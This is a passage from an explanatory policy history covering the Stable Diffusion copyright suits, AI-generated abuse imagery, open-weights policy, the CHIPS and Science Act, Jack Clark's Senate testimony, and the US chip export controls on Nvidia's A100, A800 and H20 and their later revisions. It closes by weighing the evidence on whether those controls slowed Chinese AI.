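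Free distribution can make the legal problem worse. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the American artists argue that the model itself is an infringing copy, and that distributing it amounts to distributing their works, according to JIPEL, a New York University law journal. Their argument depends largely on whether the weights contain the pictures in some form. Stable Diffusion has about 890 million weights and was trained on 2.3 billion images. At 4 bytes per weight, that is about 1.5 bytes per image, far too little to store them all. But the model card reports "some degree of memorization" of pictures that appeared repeatedly in the training data.

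The High Court in London took a narrower view. Tobitt (2025) reported that the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the court rejected Getty's claim that importing and distributing the model was secondary copyright infringement. Adde (2026) sets out this issue in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty got permission to appeal over what counts as an "infringing copy" and took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

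American courts have still not decided the main question. Six of Getty's seven claims in California survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026, but that case concerns garbled copies of Getty's trademark (Weld, *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed*, 2026). In the artists' case, the summary judgment hearing is set for September 29, 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). A newer suit over about 104,000 car photographs also names Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026).

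### Abuse imagery and policy since 2022

Eshoo's fear about images of minors proved justified. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, reported that 20,254 AI-generated images had been posted to one dark web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. Offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

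That December the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data. LAION took the dataset down and later published a cleaned version. Outsiders could find the problem because LAION had made its list of images public, and they cannot check closed developers' datasets in this way.

Adults suffered too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt at Oxford, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants built to generate images of particular people, almost all women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. People could make such images by photo editing before 2022, but each one took more skill and time.

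Closed models can cause the same kind of harm if the developer allows it. In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated Elon Musk's company xAI after its chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real women and children on request. The company could then tighten the restrictions for everyone at once, which Stability could not do with Stable Diffusion.

The evidence is thinner for other dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that existing research on cyberattacks and biological weapons was not good enough to estimate this risk. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on technology, concluded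 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

The US government briefly adopted an export control on weights. A rule of January 2025 covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open ones, the opposite of what Eshoo had wanted. The Commerce Department abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. Stable Diffusion would have fallen below the threshold anyway. Even at full speed for all 150,000 hours, the A100s would have performed only 1.7 × 10²³ operations, about a six-hundredth of the limit.

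The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

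## The CHIPS and Science Act and the path to the October 2022 chip controls

Governments can control chips more easily than released model weights, because only a few factories make the best chips. In summer 2022, Congress approved subsidies for companies to build such factories in the US, and the government then restricted which AI chips China could buy.

### The Act

The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act on July 27 and the House on July 28, and President Biden signed it on August 9. The law runs to 1,054 pages and is worth $280 billion, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. About $200 billion was for research in fields such as AI, quantum computing and robotics, according to Stanford HAI's *What the CHIPS and Science Act Means for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But for most of the research, Congress only authorised spending, which means it set targets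 and left the funding to later budgets.

Congress did provide money for chips. The total was $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturers and $13.2 billion for research and training, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, an article in the American Journal of International Law. Companies could also claim a 25% tax credit for investing in chip factories. Stanford HAI counts the credit as part of the $52 billion. CSET lists it separately, which fits the breakdown better because the manufacturing and research money already makes up nearly all of the total.

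At the time, American factories made 12% of the world's chips, down from 37% thirty years earlier, and none of the most advanced ones. CSET reported that the Commerce Department planned to spend about $28 billion of the manufacturing money on leading-edge chips.

The Act helped AI research less directly. It authorised $20 billion for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $13 billion for science and engineering education, including scholarships for AI students who agree to work for the government. It also authorised $9 billion for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly for research and standards in new industries.

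None of the eight issues of Import AI has an item on the Act. The closest is in issue 298, published two days before the Senate vote, where Clark responds to Bharath Ramsundar's proposal to move money from AI alignment to American chip factories. Clark found the argument "a bit confusing". He wanted more money for both, and said the US "desperately" needed it for chips.

The sums support Clark. A single machine in a chip factory can cost more than $100 million, probably about what donors gave to alignment research in a year. Ramsundar's proposal would therefore have paid for roughly one machine a year, while Congress was about to provide $39 billion.

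### Clark's Senate testimony

In his written testimony for the Senate hearing of September 29, seven weeks after Biden signed the Act, Clark asked Congress to fund it fully and to build the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public computing service for academics. Universities had run most of the largest AI experiments until about 2010. The computing power needed for the largest ones had since grown more than 300,000-fold, and companies now ran nearly all of them. Clark expected companies to stay ahead, but wanted academics to keep close enough to check the safety of the companies' systems.

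He also proposed testbeds, where universities and local employers could try out models on practical problems. Two of his examples were the ports of Gulfport and Seattle, in the home states of the committee's senior Republican and its chair. A public computing service would have to decide which experiments deserve a large share of its machines, and Clark thought it better to make such decisions in public than inside companies.

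Anthropic also supported the computing service, and the company's founders stood to gain from a larger supply of trained researchers. According to a footnote, one of Anthropic's models wrote the testimony's conclusion, including the request for "full appropriation" of the Act's programmes, and Clark made a few edits.

Clark's other request was for the government to measure AI progress at home and abroad, so that it would know whether the country was ahead. His own estimate was that China and the US were "at roughly the same point" in many ways. He gave this evidence:

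- American papers received 30% of citations at AI conferences in 2021, and Chinese papers about 15%.
- China published over 60% more AI papers than the US and filed 51% of the world's AI patents.
- A Chinese team had won part of ImageNet, an image recognition contest, some years before.
- Huawei had produced the first public replication of GPT-3, and Tsinghua the best open language model.
- Chinese teams wrote 58% of the top papers on re-identification, the task of recognising a person from one security camera to the next.

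This shows that China had a large and competent research community, but not that it had matched the US. The paper and patent counts measure volume, and the US led by two to one on citations. Huawei's replication was the PanGu-α model that the company had stopped training early. Both language models also followed an American design from 2020, when OpenAI and Google were already working on stronger ones. Clark left out hardware, where China depended on American designs. He also didn't mention the order to Nvidia, although it was a month old by then.

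### From the order to Nvidia to a general rule

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) quotes the company's disclosure of August 31. The order also covered systems containing the chips, and future chips about as powerful as the A100. Officials cited the risk of military use. Nvidia said it might lose $400 million in sales that quarter. AMD received a similar order for its MI250 chip.

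Nvidia also worried that the order might interfere with the H100's development, The National (2022) reported. Within a day the government allowed the exports needed for that work. Nvidia could also support American customers of the A100 until March 2023 and ship orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). Chinese customers still needed a licence.

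Issue 301, on September 6, covered the order under the line "CHIP-LOMACY becomes a CHIP-XODUS" but did not mention the exemptions. Clark called the order a significant escalation in a long process of separating the two countries' technology industries.

The order had reached Nvidia as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose controls quickly without writing a rule. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor could have sold China an equivalent chip. On September 12, *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip and tool* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022) reported that the department would turn its letters into general rules the next month. Three makers of chip factory equipment had also received letters. "They have discovered that chips are a choke point," said Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who expected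 China to catch up eventually.

The rule came on October 7. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department gave military planning, nuclear weapons design and mass surveillance as its reasons. The rule had four main parts:

- **Chips:** exporters needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the department would normally refuse it.
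- **Supercomputers:** a licence was also necessary for parts meant for very large Chinese machines.
- **Factories:** suppliers could not equip Chinese factories that made advanced chips, which for processors meant the 14 or 16 nanometre generation and newer.
- **People:** Americans needed a licence to help such factories, even with foreign equipment.

The chip controls also applied to chips made abroad with American technology. This was essential because Nvidia designs its chips in California but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

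Earlier controls had mostly depended on who the buyer was, but the department now argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it too hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. The US had previously tried to stay a certain distance ahead, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible", Kendler (2022) said in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. Fortune (2022) reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of trying to preserve its "technological hegemony".

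### The threshold, and a chip made to pass under it

A chip fell under the new control if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, and its performance score had to be at least 4,800. The score is

bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

Nvidia lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the A100, which gives 16 × 312 = 4,992. At 8 bits the speed doubles, and 8 × 624 is again 4,992. The link between chips runs at 600 GB/s. The A100 therefore met the first condition exactly and exceeded the second by 4%, so the department had evidently set the thresholds to cover it. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that can skip zeros, but the rule doesn't count those.

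A month later Nvidia was selling the A800 in China. *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that a Chinese distributor listed the chip's link at 400 GB/s. The other specifications were reportedly almost the same as the A100's (HotHardware, *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*). The performance score was still 4,992, but even with the 64 GB/s of the ordinary connection to the server, the total would be only 464 GB/s, so the chip did not meet the first condition and needed no licence.

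The effect of the slower link depended on the job. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, and each exchange takes 1.5 times as long at 400 GB/s as at 600 GB/s. A training run that spent a tenth of its time on exchanges would take about 5% longer. An analyst quoted by Lee called the change a clear downgrade for data centres with thousands of chips, but for many buyers it was small.

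### Clark's three bets

Clark saw three bets by some officials behind the order to Nvidia. The first was that AI training chips mattered and the United States shouldn't sell them freely to a rival. The second was that American chips were well ahead of Chinese ones. The third, which he suggested more tentatively, was that AI might soon gain powerful new abilities and it would be unwise to sell a rival the means to build them.

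The second bet was the easiest to check in 2022. Tsinghua's team had adapted GLM-130B's code to Chinese chips but still did the final training on A100s. In issue 304, however, Clark reported that researchers at the same university had trained CodeGeeX, a code-writing model with 13 billion weights, on 1,536 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. He found this "pretty interesting" given the ban.

CodeGeeX showed that large training runs on Huawei chips were possible. The usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens gives 6 × 13 billion × 850 billion = 6.6 × 10²² operations, about a fifth as many as GLM-130B took. Huawei designed the Ascend 910, but TSMC manufactured it until American rules ended that arrangement in 2020. China could design a competitive chip, but it was much less clear that it could make enough of them.

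Clark's list leaves out the bet that people have argued about most since, that the controls would hold China back more than they pushed it to build its own industry. He came closer to it in October, in issue 307, when he recommended an analysis by Gregory Allen of CSIS and described the controls as "designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry". That was accurate for advanced chips, since the rule cut off equipment, parts and American staff at once, but too broad for the industry as a whole, because Chinese factories could still buy equipment for the older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances.

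### The Act's money since 2022

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded more than $30 billion of the $39 billion for manufacturing, mostly to Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron. The US had been making no advanced chips until TSMC began producing them in Arizona in late 2024. Other projects fell behind schedule, including Intel's first Ohio factory, which the company postponed to 2030 or later.

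In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with money it had already promised Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the Act and $3.2 billion from a programme for military chips. *Does White House Stand Between Nvidia and $50 Billion?* (Lee, 2025), a critical opinion column, reports that Intel warned investors the stake could hurt its sales abroad. Congress had by then raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% for factories whose construction starts by the end of 2026.

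The research half of the Act did worse. Clark had advised Congress to fund the Act fully, but for 2024 it gave the NSF about $9 billion of the nearly $16 billion authorised. In January 2024 the NSF started a small pilot of the public computing service, and companies donated some of the chips and computing time. NIST also began measuring foreign AI. In September 2025 its AI centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind the best American ones.

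### The controls since 2022

The A800 was legal for about a year, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the first rule's test in October 2023. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), the new rule dropped the condition on link speed and added one on performance density, the performance score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers couldn't avoid the limit by combining many small chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that the Commerce Department wanted to restrict chips that fell below the old limit but were still useful for training military AI. Nvidia listed the A800, the similar H800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090, among the products affected (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports*).

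Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit within the new limits. Its score was 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400. It was slow at the arithmetic used in training, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

| Chip | Performance score | Link (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required from August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
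| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licences considered case by case from January 2026 |

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). That summer the government changed course and agreed to grant licences, but demanded 15% of the revenue. Nvidia warned that the arrangement could bring lawsuits and favour competitors who didn't have to pay. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

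In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. A Commerce Department rule the following month let exporters apply to sell chips with a performance score below 21,000, provided an American laboratory tested them first and China received no more than half as many as American customers did. Nvidia's newer B200 scores 36,000, so it remained over the limit. The H200 has more than three times the score of the A100, which the government considered too dangerous to sell to China in 2022.

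### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The best evidence that they did comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The shortage of computing power that 快科技 described had not ended by late 2026. Domestic supply could not fill the gap quickly. In June 2025 a senior Commerce official estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was shipping millions.

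The quality of Chinese models is evidence on the other side. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American ones in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also did well in 2026, even though the company is on the Entity List. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, according to Fortune (2025).

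Neither Huang nor Anthropic is neutral on the controls. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips, and Anthropic, which has lobbied for stricter controls, competes with the Chinese developers.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against controls than it first appears. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal under the 2022 rule for the same reason as the A800, so V3 shows what a gap in the rule allowed. Smuggling also weakened the controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Companies also stockpiled chips before each new limit, which delayed its effect.

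The controls probably slowed China, but they did not stop it from building models close to the best. A chip shortage limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, and a ranking of its best model does not measure either. Nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have come with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, so any estimate of the delay in months is largely guesswork. The effect on Huawei is just as hard to isolate, because China was already spending heavily on its own chips before 2022.
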